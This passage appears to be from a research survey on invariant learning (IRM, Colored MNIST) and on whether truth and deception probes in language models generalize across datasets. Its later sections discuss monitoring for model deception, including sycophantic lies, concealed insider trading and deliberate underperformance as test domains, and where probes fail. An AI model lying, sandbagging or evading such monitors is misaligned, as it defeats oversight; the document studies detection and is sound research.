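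ERM and IRM give different results when the inputs include effects of Y, or features that share a hidden cause with it. In the linear model that Ahuja and colleagues study, ERM then converges to a biased predictor, and more data from the same environments does not remove the bias. IRM gets close to the right predictor if the environments satisfy the linear condition of Arjovsky and colleagues. Let ε be the violation of the IRM constraint that the search tolerates. The distance from the right predictor shrinks with √ε, while the sufficient number of samples grows with 1/ε², so halving the distance multiplies that number by sixteen.

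Adding environments also raises the number of samples required. The guarantee holds only if ε is below a limit, and with equally large environments that limit is inversely proportional to their number. The bound on the total sample then grows with the square of the number of environments, so doubling the environments quadruples the total and doubles the samples needed in each. Dividing the samples unevenly also raises the bound. With the number of environments fixed, halving the smallest one's share quadruples it. If Y is a polynomial of degree p in its causes, the number of environments in the guarantee grows with the number of input dimensions raised to the power p, and the number of samples grows with the square of the number of environments.

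These are upper bounds on what a search needs, and a particular problem may need far less. But they show a trade-off between identification and statistical power. A search needs enough environments to exclude false solutions, but each environment it adds needs enough inputs to enforce the constraint there.

Ahuja and colleagues also trained IRM and ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST, a digit task in which colour is a misleading clue. Each version had two training environments and between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. In the original version, images labelled 1 were green 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. In the version with covariate shift, the two methods did about equally well. In the other three, IRM did better, and ERM's test error stayed high at every sample size.

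IRM's advantage over ERM mattered least in practice when a hidden common cause linked colour and label. Its error was 0.45, compared with 0.70 for ERM, but random guessing would give 0.50. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this kind of shift may need more samples.

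## Experiments in which the invariant features are known

The identification theorems assume unlimited data and a search that always finds the best solution. To see what happens without those assumptions, researchers have built datasets whose invariant features they chose, then checked whether an algorithm finds those features. Most of these experiments train image or text classifiers and do not test explanations of a model's internals. But their results can be scored against a known right answer, which studies of real language models lack.

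### Varying the number of environments

For linear problems, IRM should need one more environment than there are environmental features. An appendix to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* tests this on data drawn exactly from the paper's model, with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features alone give an accuracy of 71.9%. The environmental features allow 99.8% on data like the training data, so a search for accurate predictors is likely to use them. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained IRM on a growing number of environments and tested it on new ones. They then reversed the environmental means in the test data, so these features pointed to the wrong label.

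With up to six environments, IRM performed like ERM, doing well on ordinary test data and very badly on the reversed data. With more than six, it performed much like the best invariant predictor. It occasionally succeeded with exactly six, and the paper suggests this is because the false solution then shrinks from a whole subspace to a single point, which an optimizer can easily miss.

The threshold therefore appears where the theorem predicts, but only after careful tuning. Training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were right, and Rosenfeld and colleagues searched for one setting that worked in all five runs. Someone who didn't know the right answer could not have told whether training failed because of poor tuning or too few environments.

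In a second simulation in the same appendix, with all variances set to 1, a predictor that uses only environmental features can beat the invariant one until the number of environments reaches roughly the number of environmental features minus the number of invariant ones. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, that threshold is about 90 environments, so a search with far fewer can still favor the environmental predictor.

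Chen and colleagues varied the number of environments in a harder version of the problem, with three invariant features, 32 environmental features and 1,000 samples per environment. They compared their own method, iterative feature matching, with IRM, ERM and CORAL, an older method that trains a classifier while penalizing differences in the features' means and covariances between environments. Both matching methods needed far fewer environments than IRM and ERM, and iterative feature matching did best.

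This sweep ran from 3 to 15 environments, fewer than the 33 at which IRM should start to work. It also can't show that the number of environments iterative feature matching needs grows only logarithmically with the number of environmental features, because there were always 32 such features. Chen and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test environments, which is impossible when the right answer is unknown.

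Their other experiment, Noised MNIST, keeps the number of environments at 12 and varies the network. Each image of a digit gets an extra row of 28 noisy pixels. In training, the average of this noise depends on the digit in the same way in every environment, but its covariance changes between environments. In the test data, the noise is unrelated to the digit. With a three-layer network, IRM did no better than ERM, even with 12 environments. CORAL gained about 13 points when it matched every layer instead of only the last, but most of that gain disappeared when all three layers had the same width. The design favours methods that compare covariances, because Chen and colleagues made the noise's covariance unstable.

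### Two environments and one misleading feature

Colored MNIST is the standard example of a problem where two environments are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25, so that a perfect reader of shapes would be right 75% of the time.
3. Colour each image red or green to match its final label, but use the wrong colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

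Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, then misleads in the test.

| Method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

Two environments are enough because there is only one environmental feature, and its relation to the label differs between the two environments. The next table gives the probability that the label is 1, given the information about the image that a predictor uses.

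| What the predictor knows | Colour wrong 20% of the time | Colour wrong 10% of the time | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both indicate 1 | 92% | 96% | 25% |
| Shape indicates 1, colour indicates 0 | 43% | 25% | 96% |
| Shape indicates 1, colour unknown | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Any predictor that uses colour would have to give different probabilities in the two training environments. Most of the evidence comes from images where shape and colour disagree, which make up about a third of the training data. Similarly, the most useful inputs to collect for a probe are those on which the candidate direction and a rival feature make different predictions.

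Arjovsky and colleagues note that IRM's predictor was not perfectly invariant, especially at extreme outputs, where there were few images to estimate the relation from. They also point out that matching the features' distribution given the label could work equally well here, because the mix of digits is the same in every environment. Colored MNIST therefore can't show which kind of invariance to require.

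The same paper has a test with ten causal and ten non-causal variables and three environments of 1,000 samples each. Its eight versions differ in whether a hidden common cause exists, whether the variables are mixed together, and where the noise varies. IRM estimated the true coefficients more accurately than ERM or ICP in all eight, and its error was usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP, which is conservative by design, rejected most variables, including many true causes.

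Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted the design of Colored MNIST to text. They took sentences labelled by sentiment, removed the final punctuation, and added a full stop for a positive label or an exclamation mark for a negative one. The error rates for the labels and the added punctuation were those of Colored MNIST. ERM's accuracy was 71% and 82% on new sentences from the two training environments, but 30% where the punctuation was misleading. IRM scored 61.4% there, almost the same as the 61.5% of a model trained without the added punctuation.

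The classifier only averaged word vectors, and each test environment held about 290 sentences, so the result is weak evidence about large language models. But the construction is easy to reuse. Before testing a probe on real prompts, a researcher can plant a known cue in those prompts at different strengths, fit a probe that relies on the cue, and check whether the invariance test detects that reliance in the planned environments.

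### Widening the gap between environments

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that a large shift between training environments helps any method, including ERM. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P; Q) = average of log(p/q) over samples from P,

where p and q are the densities of the two environments. It is 0 when the environments are identical. In Colored MNIST, only the colour's error rate changes. The divergence, in the direction that makes it larger, is 0.04 between error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.51 between 0.1 and 0.5.

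Their main theorem considers E environments with noise-free labels, in which no two differ by more than α. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of environments whose correct labelling rule a predictor misses by some margin is at most

1 − (α + log 2)/log(E − 1) + √(log(1/δ)/(2E)).

This falls as α rises, so a larger permitted shift appears to give a better guarantee. The proof is wrong because it treats the lower bound on average error from Fano's inequality as an upper bound. The theorem itself is also false. It claims to hold for every predictor, and because α is only an upper limit, identical environments satisfy its assumption for any α. With enough environments, it would therefore guarantee good results even for a predictor that is wrong in all of them.

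The experiments don't depend on the theorem, which would require at least five environments at a divergence of 0.51. Zheng and Teng used two environments and compared a shallow pair with a deep pair. The table shows accuracy in the test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time.

| Method | Colour error 0.1 and 0.2 | Colour error 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| V-REx, which penalizes differences in error between environments | 28.0% | 49.4% |
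| IRM with its multiplier fixed at 1 | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| IRM with a trained multiplier | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Every method that could see colour did better with the deep pair. To check what the classifiers had learned, Zheng and Teng also swapped the colours of the test images. On images where colour was wrong 10% of the time, the swap changed ERM's accuracy by 55 points after training on the shallow pair and by 33 after training on the deep one. For IRM with a trained multiplier, the changes were 67 and 10 points.

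However, the comparison changes two things at once. Raising the second environment's colour error rate from 0.2 to 0.5 widens the gap between the environments, but also raises the average colour error from 0.15 to 0.30. Since the labels are wrong 25% of the time, colour goes from being a better clue than shape to a worse one. ERM's improvement must come from this change in the average, because ERM uses only the pooled data. Equal samples with error rates of 0.1 and 0.5 pool to exactly the same distribution as two samples with error rates of 0.3, so the gap itself makes no difference to ERM. The same objection applies to a longer sweep in the paper, in which ERM's accuracy rose by about six points for every 0.1 added to the second error rate.

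The shallow pair has the same error rates as the original Colored MNIST, yet neither version of IRM came close to the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues report. Zheng and Teng trained on about 6,000 images, a tenth of the usual data, and took their settings from existing code without tuning them. Even in this smaller sample, the two colour error rates differ by about eleven standard errors, so the data contained ample evidence that colour was unstable, but the search did not use it.

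Choe and colleagues had already run a better-controlled experiment in 2020. They widened the gap between the environments' colour error rates symmetrically around an average of 0.2, so the pooled data stayed the same and colour remained the better clue. Any improvement therefore had to come from the difference between environments. IRM beat ERM as soon as there was a gap, scored above chance from a gap of 0.05, and kept improving as the gap widened, approaching the 70.6% accuracy of a model trained on grayscale images.

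This is the clearest evidence that depth matters when the number of environments is fixed. It also shows that searching for invariant features takes much more data than testing a known one. At a gap of 0.05, a test with about 1,000 images per environment would have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate of colour varies, while IRM, which has to search, only just beat chance with 25,000 per environment.

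Choe and colleagues then made shape unstable as well. They kept the colour error rates at 0.1 and 0.2 and let the share of flipped labels differ between the two environments, with an average of 0.25. A difference of 0.05 did not lower IRM's accuracy, which was 70.4%. At 0.1, where shape and colour were equally unstable, accuracy fell to about 50%. At larger differences, IRM relied increasingly on colour. IRM favours whichever feature varies less across the environments it is trained on, even if that feature is the wrong one. If two teams of annotators label refusals by different rules, a search for a stable direction may therefore pick out a feature of the prompts that varies less than the labelling does.

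### Letting an algorithm choose the split

The environments in Colored MNIST are far from the most informative ones possible. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, merged the two training environments and let an algorithm divide the images again:

1. Train a reference model by ERM and freeze it.
2. Assign the examples to two environments so that the reference model violates the invariance condition as badly as possible.
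3. Train a new model from scratch with an invariance method on those environments.

If the reference model relies only on colour, the best split puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour's accuracy is then 100% in one environment and 0% in the other, compared with 80% and 90% in the original split. Both splits have two environments, but this one makes the difference in colour's accuracy as large as possible.

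The table compares ERM with an invariance method that uses either the inferred split or the groups the dataset provides. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, that method was GroupDRO, which minimizes the error of the worst group. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled for toxicity.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | Inferred split | Provided groups |
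|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, accuracy on the worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

The inferred split beat the provided one only on Colored MNIST, by about one standard deviation between runs. On the other two datasets, it recovered much of the benefit of knowing the groups. But for CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned all the methods on the accuracy of the worst validation group, which can't be measured without group labels.

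The advantage on Colored MNIST also depends on the reference model relying on colour rather than shape. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels; the more labels are flipped, the less useful shape is for predicting them. With more than 20% flipped, the reference model learned colour, and the inferred split matched or beat the original one. Between 10% and 20%, the inferred split did worse than the original but better than ERM. Below 10%, the reference model learned shape, so the algorithm built environments in which shape looked unstable, and the method failed. A reference model hard-coded to use only colour worked at every share of flipped labels.

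*ProME* (2026) points out that a split based on a fixed reference model reflects how that model represents the data, and the model trained afterwards may represent it differently. The paper proposes drawing the split from a checkpoint of the same training run instead. For probes, this suggests that a split built from one probe's errors may reveal little about another probe's weaknesses.

Using such a split as a test is riskier than using it for training. Creager and colleagues show that splitting the examples by label is one way to violate invariance as much as possible. Even a sound explanation fails under that split. Held-out data would not help, because the rule for assigning new examples would still use their labels. The opposite mistake is to try several splits and report one in which a favoured explanation looks stable. Either way, the researcher has chosen the split for its result,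 so the result is no longer evidence about the explanation.

An inferred split can still suggest what to test. On Waterbirds, the algorithm grouped most images of landbirds on water with most images of waterbirds on land in one environment. Someone who looked through those images would notice the backgrounds. They could then collect and test on new images in which background and species vary independently, so that the label would no longer determine which environment an example belongs to.

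Comparisons between methods need a similar precaution, because if each method infers its own environments, a better score may come from how it divides the data or from its training objective. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) separates the two effects by applying different training objectives to the same environment assignments.

### Realistic benchmarks

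In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, compared IRM and similar methods with ERM on various image classification tasks. According to Creager and colleagues' summary, no invariance method consistently beat ERM when the settings for every method were chosen carefully and fairly. Choosing settings is harder here than in the planted experiments because researchers can't use the test environment to do it.

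Later work has tried more to explain this finding than to overturn it. Zheng and Teng describe a 2024 analysis that attributes it to the small number of training environments. They object that this doesn't explain why ERM sometimes does well with few environments. They point instead to the size of the shift, but they tested this only on synthetic data because they could not control the shift in real data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, the 2026 study of text in which every IRM variant beat ERM, also inserted its misleading cues artificially.

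*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, lists four ways for invariance methods to fail:

- There are too few environments.
- The division into environments does not expose the mechanism that matters.
- The representation collapses to features that are invariant but uninformative.
- The optimizer solves the problem badly.

We cannot tell these apart from a benchmark score, because nobody knows which features of a realistic image are invariant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding is therefore good evidence that we shouldn't expect a search for invariant features to work on whatever datasets exist. It is much weaker evidence about testing a fixed explanation, because that involves no training and no choice of penalty.

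### How the results compare with the theorems

The next table compares experiments in which IRM had a known number of environmental features with the linear threshold, which is one more environment than the number of those features.

| Experiment | Environmental features | Threshold | Environments used | Result for IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | 6 | 7 | Up to 6 and beyond | Close to the invariant predictor above 6, occasionally at 6 |
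| Chen and colleagues, Gaussian data | 32 | 33 | 3 to 15 | Well behind feature matching |
| Chen and colleagues, Noised MNIST | 28 | 29 | 12 | No better than ERM |
| Arjovsky and colleagues, Colored MNIST | 1 | 2 | 2 | 66.9%, against 17.1% for ERM |
| Arjovsky and colleagues, ten causal and ten non-causal variables | 10 | 11 | 3 | Closest to the true coefficients |

Only the last row contradicts the threshold. The predictor there has 20 coefficients, and each environment imposes one equation on them, so three environments leave many false solutions that satisfy the penalty. IRM still found a solution close to the true one, probably because a single noise scale controls how the environments differ, whereas the theorem allows every environmental feature to shift in its own way.

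Colored MNIST favours IRM in another way. Its classifiers are non-linear networks, for which theory guarantees no number of environments to be enough unless the training data cover the situations in which people will use the predictor. The training data in Colored MNIST do cover them. Colour is wrong for 15% of the training images on average, or about 7,500 out of 50,000, so every combination of digit, colour and label occurs many times. The test environment changes only how common each combination is.

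Prompt datasets for language models rarely cover every combination of features. If every request for code in a dataset is harmless and every harmful request is in plain English, a direction that tracks code could pass for one that tracks harmlessness. More prompts from the same sources would not supply the missing combinations, so the researcher would have to write harmful requests for code and harmless ones in plain English.

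## Probes trained and tested across many datasets

A truth probe separates true statements or correct answers from false ones using only a model's activations. Researchers have trained truth probes on between one and 41 datasets, so these probes offer the most direct evidence on how many environments an explanation of a language model needs. Researchers judge a probe mainly by how well it performs on datasets it was not trained on, because there is no known correct direction to compare it with.

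Many of these studies report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true example above a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing, and below 0.5 when the probe tends to rank false examples above true ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking within one dataset, so it can't show whether a given score means the same thing in another.

### From one dataset to forty-one

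Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a probe on Llama 2 7B using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat human falsehoods. The probe was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% on those eight.

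They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which come from three other kinds of task. Accuracy averaged 69% with logistic regression and 70% with a mass-mean probe, whose direction runs from the average activation of the false examples to the average of the true ones. Accuracy generally rose as they added training tasks.

Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800, although the procedure also used 100 validation examples per dataset to choose which parts of the model to use as the probe's input. Ten examples from each of 41 datasets total 410, about half of what a single dataset could contribute in the main experiment.

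Adding datasets helps more than adding examples from the same dataset, because extra examples don't reduce the error caused by variation between datasets, as the variance formula for random environments implies. Suppose the mass-mean direction in each dataset is the sum of a shared truth direction and a component specific to that dataset, which is twice as long and points in an unrelated direction. With one dataset and unlimited examples, the cosine between the fitted direction and the shared one is 0.45. Averaging over 41 datasets mostly cancels the dataset-specific components and raises the cosine to 0.95.

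Training on many datasets cancels out a misleading feature only if the feature's link to truth differs between datasets, so one that goes with truth in all 41 keeps its full strength. Authorship may be such a feature, because when a text-generation dataset came with only a correct answer, Liu and colleagues mostly had GPT-4-turbo write the false one. A direction that tracks machine-written text could then look like a truth direction on many datasets, and adding more datasets built the same way would not reveal the problem.

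This was pooled training, a form of ERM, so the fit did not compare how the score relates to truth across datasets. The evaluation on unseen tasks comes closer to an invariance test because the direction was already frozen, but it measures only average accuracy. The mass-mean probe's accuracy ranged from 59% on one set of short questions to 83% on another. Some of that spread may come from differences in how well the model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, because the labels record only whether an answer is correct.

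Adding training data from the test datasets raised the logistic probe's average score from 69% to 79%, and its score on a set of news summaries from 64% to 90%. Those summaries must contain clues to the label that the probe had not learned to use from the other tasks.

### Negation as a deep shift

A few well-chosen datasets can rule out explanations that many similar datasets would leave open. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". A probe trained on these might track truth, or it might track how strongly the model associates Paris with France. Adding "not" separates the two, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but the model still predicts "France" as the most likely country to come next.

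In Llama 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model assigns to it is 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, it is 0.95, and for their negations, −0.89. Each pair of datasets covers the same facts in almost the same words, yet the correlation between truth and the misleading feature, probability, changes sign.

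Training probes on statements together with their negations improved accuracy on other datasets. Much of the gain was on other negated statements, which is less surprising. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although both look quite unlike the rest of the test data.

Pooling was enough here because the added dataset reverses the misleading correlation. In an equal mix of city statements and their negations, the correlation between probability and truth falls from 0.85 to roughly 0.1, so a probe gains little by using probability. If the second dataset had a correlation of 0.6, the correlation in the mix would still be about 0.7. A pooled probe would keep relying on probability, and only comparing the two datasets could reveal that the correlation varies.

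Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, express the same idea as an equation. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction that reverses when the statement is negated.

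True and false affirmative statements differ along t_G + t_P, while true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. Averaging the two differences gives t_G, so under this equation two kinds of statement are enough to identify it. Affirmative statements alone can't separate t_G from t_P, however many are used, which explains why earlier probes failed on negations.

The data covered six topics, each in six versions: affirmative and negated statements in English, the same two in German, and statements joined by "and" or by "or". In Llama 3 8B, the direction t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. Adding the joined statements to the training data improved results on them only marginally, and neither they nor the German statements revealed another major truth-related direction. Most of the information came from adding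 negated statements to affirmative ones.

After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction it used failed on other topics. They therefore used equal numbers of statements from every topic, so that features specific to one topic would not dominate the fit.

The same study shows that testing across six topics written to similar templates can fail to distinguish a robust probe from a fragile one. Bürger and colleagues compared their own method, which uses t_G, with ordinary logistic regression. When they held out one topic for testing, their method scored 94% and logistic regression scored 95%. They then tested both on answers that the model itself gave in role-played scenarios, some of which included a reason to lie. Their method again scored 94%, but logistic regression scored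 only 79%.

Even t_G does not satisfy the strict invariance condition. Affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds along it, so two statements with the same projection can have different chances of being true. In the survey researchers' terms, t_G comes closer to metric invariance than to scalar invariance. Bürger and colleagues correct for the difference in thresholds by giving the classifier a second number that indicates whether the statement is negated.

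### Seven tasks with seven directions

Those studies used short, simple statements. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B.

Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on any one of three general-knowledge datasets also worked on the other two, but there was little transfer to or from the biology and arithmetic datasets. The cosine between two probes' weights was above 0.7 for the most similar pair of datasets and below 0.5 for most others. Probes with lower cosines tended to transfer less well, with a correlation of 0.59. When the probes were forced to use few activations, most pairs shared less than 15% of them.

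A probe trained on six of the tasks pooled together did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six tasks' individual probes also fell short, even though the weights were set using labels from the seventh task. The seventh task's direction must therefore lie at least partly outside the span of the other six. A non-linear mixture of 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe.

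"Orthogonal" overstates the evidence from the cosines. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space used here typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The failures on held-out tasks are stronger evidence than the cosines.

### Why separately fitted probes look unrelated

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that poor transfer between two datasets does not rule out a direction that works on both. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and they used ten domains:

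- Five contain true and false statements of different kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics.
- One contains sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise.
- One inverts expectations. The prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so false statements are what the user expects, and true statements count as lies.
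- Three come from earlier tests of deception: insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

Probes trained on any one of the first five domains worked on the other four, but were close to chance on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five basic kinds of truth. But a single probe trained on all ten domains did well on all of them.

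Comparing two probes' weights is a poor way to tell whether the probes agree. Activations in this model have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along far fewer. The paper's main text puts the effective number below 100, and its appendix puts it below 200. Weights along the remaining dimensions barely affect a probe's scores, so the training data hardly constrain them. Two probes trained separately can therefore have different weights there because of noise and still give similar scores.

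Suppose two probes have identical weights along 100 dimensions where the activations have variance 1. Along the other 8,092 dimensions, the variance is 0.0001, and the two probes' weights are unrelated, with nine times the squared length of the weights along the first 100. The cosine between the probes is then 0.1, so they look nearly orthogonal, but their scores on inputs have a correlation of 0.999.

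Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much the activations vary. For probes w_A and w_B, and a test dataset with covariance matrix Σ, their similarity is

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Across pairs of datasets, a straight line fitted to this correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

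The high R² is less surprising than it sounds because one of the two probes in each comparison was trained on the test domain itself. The measure therefore reflects how closely a transferred probe agrees with one already known to work there. It can explain a failure afterwards but can't predict performance on a new domain without labels. The result weakens only the argument based on cosines, because the probes of Azizian and colleagues still failed on held-out tasks.

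If all misleading features lay in the 100 or 200 effective dimensions, the dimension-counting bound for IRM would require at most a couple of hundred environments rather than thousands, though that is still far more than ten. This estimate may be too low. True and false statements in these data were mixed together along the directions of greatest variance, and truth was encoded in less variable directions, where a misleading feature could also lie.

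### What success on every training domain can hide

Ying and colleagues scored their pooled probe by cross-validation, so the test examples were new but came from the same ten domains as the training examples. Azizian and colleagues ran a similar test, and their pooled probe also performed almost as well as the task-specific ones. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, and differ mainly in what they conclude when a pooled probe works on the domains it was trained on.

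A probe trained on many domains can score well on all of them even if they share no truth direction. Suppose ten domains each have their own truth direction, at right angles to the others. Within a domain, true and false examples lie eight standard deviations apart along that domain's direction, and the other nine directions contain only noise with the same standard deviation. A probe fitted to one domain is at chance on the rest, but the sum of all ten directions has an AUROC of 0.96 in every domain. In an eleventh domain, whose direction is at right angles to all ten, the sum has an AUROC of 0.5.

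Testing a probe on a domain left out of its training distinguishes a shared direction from a sum of domain-specific ones, which testing on held-out examples from the training domains does not do. Probes transfer to held-out domains among the five basic kinds of truth, so those domains share something. The evidence for a direction common to all ten domains is weaker, because every probe that covers all ten was trained on all ten.

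The pooled direction also can't represent just literal truth. In the expectation-inverted data, true statements have the label that false ones have elsewhere, so a direction that ranked statements only by truth would score near 1 on ordinary facts and near 0 on this data. The score of 0.28 is therefore a failure for a claim about honesty, but not for a claim about literal truth, because this environment changes the labelling rule.

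Further experiments support partial sharing. Ying and colleagues erased the information that predicts one kind of truth and retrained probes on the others. The new probes still worked in their own domains but transferred to only some of the other domains. In a model fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six domains had the most weight, more than a direction shared by all domains or directions specific to one.

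How well a probe transfers between kinds of truth also depends on the version of the model, so a direction that passes an invariance test in one version needs testing again in the next. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller.

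### Stable directions that do not steer

A probe that works everywhere might still read information that the model doesn't use. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 8B by first separating general directions from specific ones:

1. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this to obtain several general directions.
2. They then removed the general directions and trained a probe on each domain separately, using what was left.

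The specific directions were accurate in their own domains and mostly near chance elsewhere. To measure how each direction affected answers, the researchers shifted the model's activations along one direction at a time on 1,024 factual questions. They compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

Specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by 0.05 on average, which improved the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07, which worsened the odds by about 7%. The general direction's stability across every domain therefore did not show that the model uses it when it answers.

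This limits what any invariance test on a probe can establish, although the experiment's effects are small and its questions are all factual, which favors directions trained on facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one, so the general direction may have failed because it mixes the sycophancy direction with those trained on facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be sums of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, a general direction could still be useful for monitoring.

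Marks and Tegmark also found that a probe that is more stable across datasets sometimes has a weaker causal effect. They added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated them like genuine true statements. They also ran the reverse experiment on true statements. In Llama 2 13B, adding "smaller than" statements to the mass-mean probe's training data made the probe more accurate on the Spanish words but weakened its effect on the model's labels for them. The effect did not weaken in Llama 2 70B.

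In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The method of Bürger and colleagues transferred poorly between these datasets, yet its direction steered outputs nearly as well as the best one. The transfer was poor partly because the task was harder, since the probe had to label statements about invented places and drugs as neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, trained on all three labels, both transferred between datasets and steered outputs.

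The steering figures in the table use a different scale in each study, so they are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Direction | Transfer | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | General | High on all the domains in its training data | −0.07 |
| Ying and colleagues | Specific | Mostly near chance on other domains | +0.05 |
| Marks and Tegmark, 13B | "Larger than" | Lower of the two | 0.71 and 0.79 |
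| Marks and Tegmark, 13B | "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Higher of the two | 0.26 and 0.53 |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Method of Bürger and colleagues | Poor | 0.41 |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Their own method | Best of those tested | 0.44 |

Interventions need several environments too, since a direction that improves factual answers may do nothing, or do harm, elsewhere.

### Deception probes and the prompt they share

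Deception probes have the same problems, often more severely. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every domain used the same template to make the model lie, so the probe may have learned the template. The three subjects count as three environments, but comparing them can't rule out this most obvious rival explanation because it fits all three equally well.

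Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, varied the kind of deception instead. The table gives AUROC for the largest model tested, Gemma 3 27B.

| Training data | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicting its own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicting its own belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe scores 1.00 on its own dataset, but most do no better than chance on the others. A follow-up analysis in the same paper gives an average of 0.60 for these transfers instead of 0.42, so the individual figures are uncertain, but both averages are far below 1.00.

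Kumar also tested the probe for instructed lies on answers in eight styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm. In the 27B model, its average AUROC fell to 0.485. A second experiment read a different layer, where the probe averaged 0.921 on four of the styles when trained without any added styles, and 0.983 when the other four were added to its training data. The change of layer therefore accounts for most of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983. The estimated benefit of adding styles is 0.06, mostly on sarcastic and Shakespearean answers.

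Adding styles could not remove a confound in the instructed-lies data. Every deceptive example has a system prompt that tells the model to lie, so the instruction predicts the label perfectly in every style. The model sometimes answered correctly anyway, and those answers may make up 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive. The probe flagged them as reliably as it flagged actual lies. Kumar concludes that the probe probably responds to the instruction and not to the deception. A better environment would include lies that the model was not instructed to tell.

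A model can contain a transferable signal even when a probe transfers poorly. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.71 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. They then restricted the probe to a few of the role-play activations' 100 principal components, the directions of greatest variance. With the right 15 or so components, the scores rose to 0.93 and 0.83, even though the probe's weights were still fitted only to role-play.

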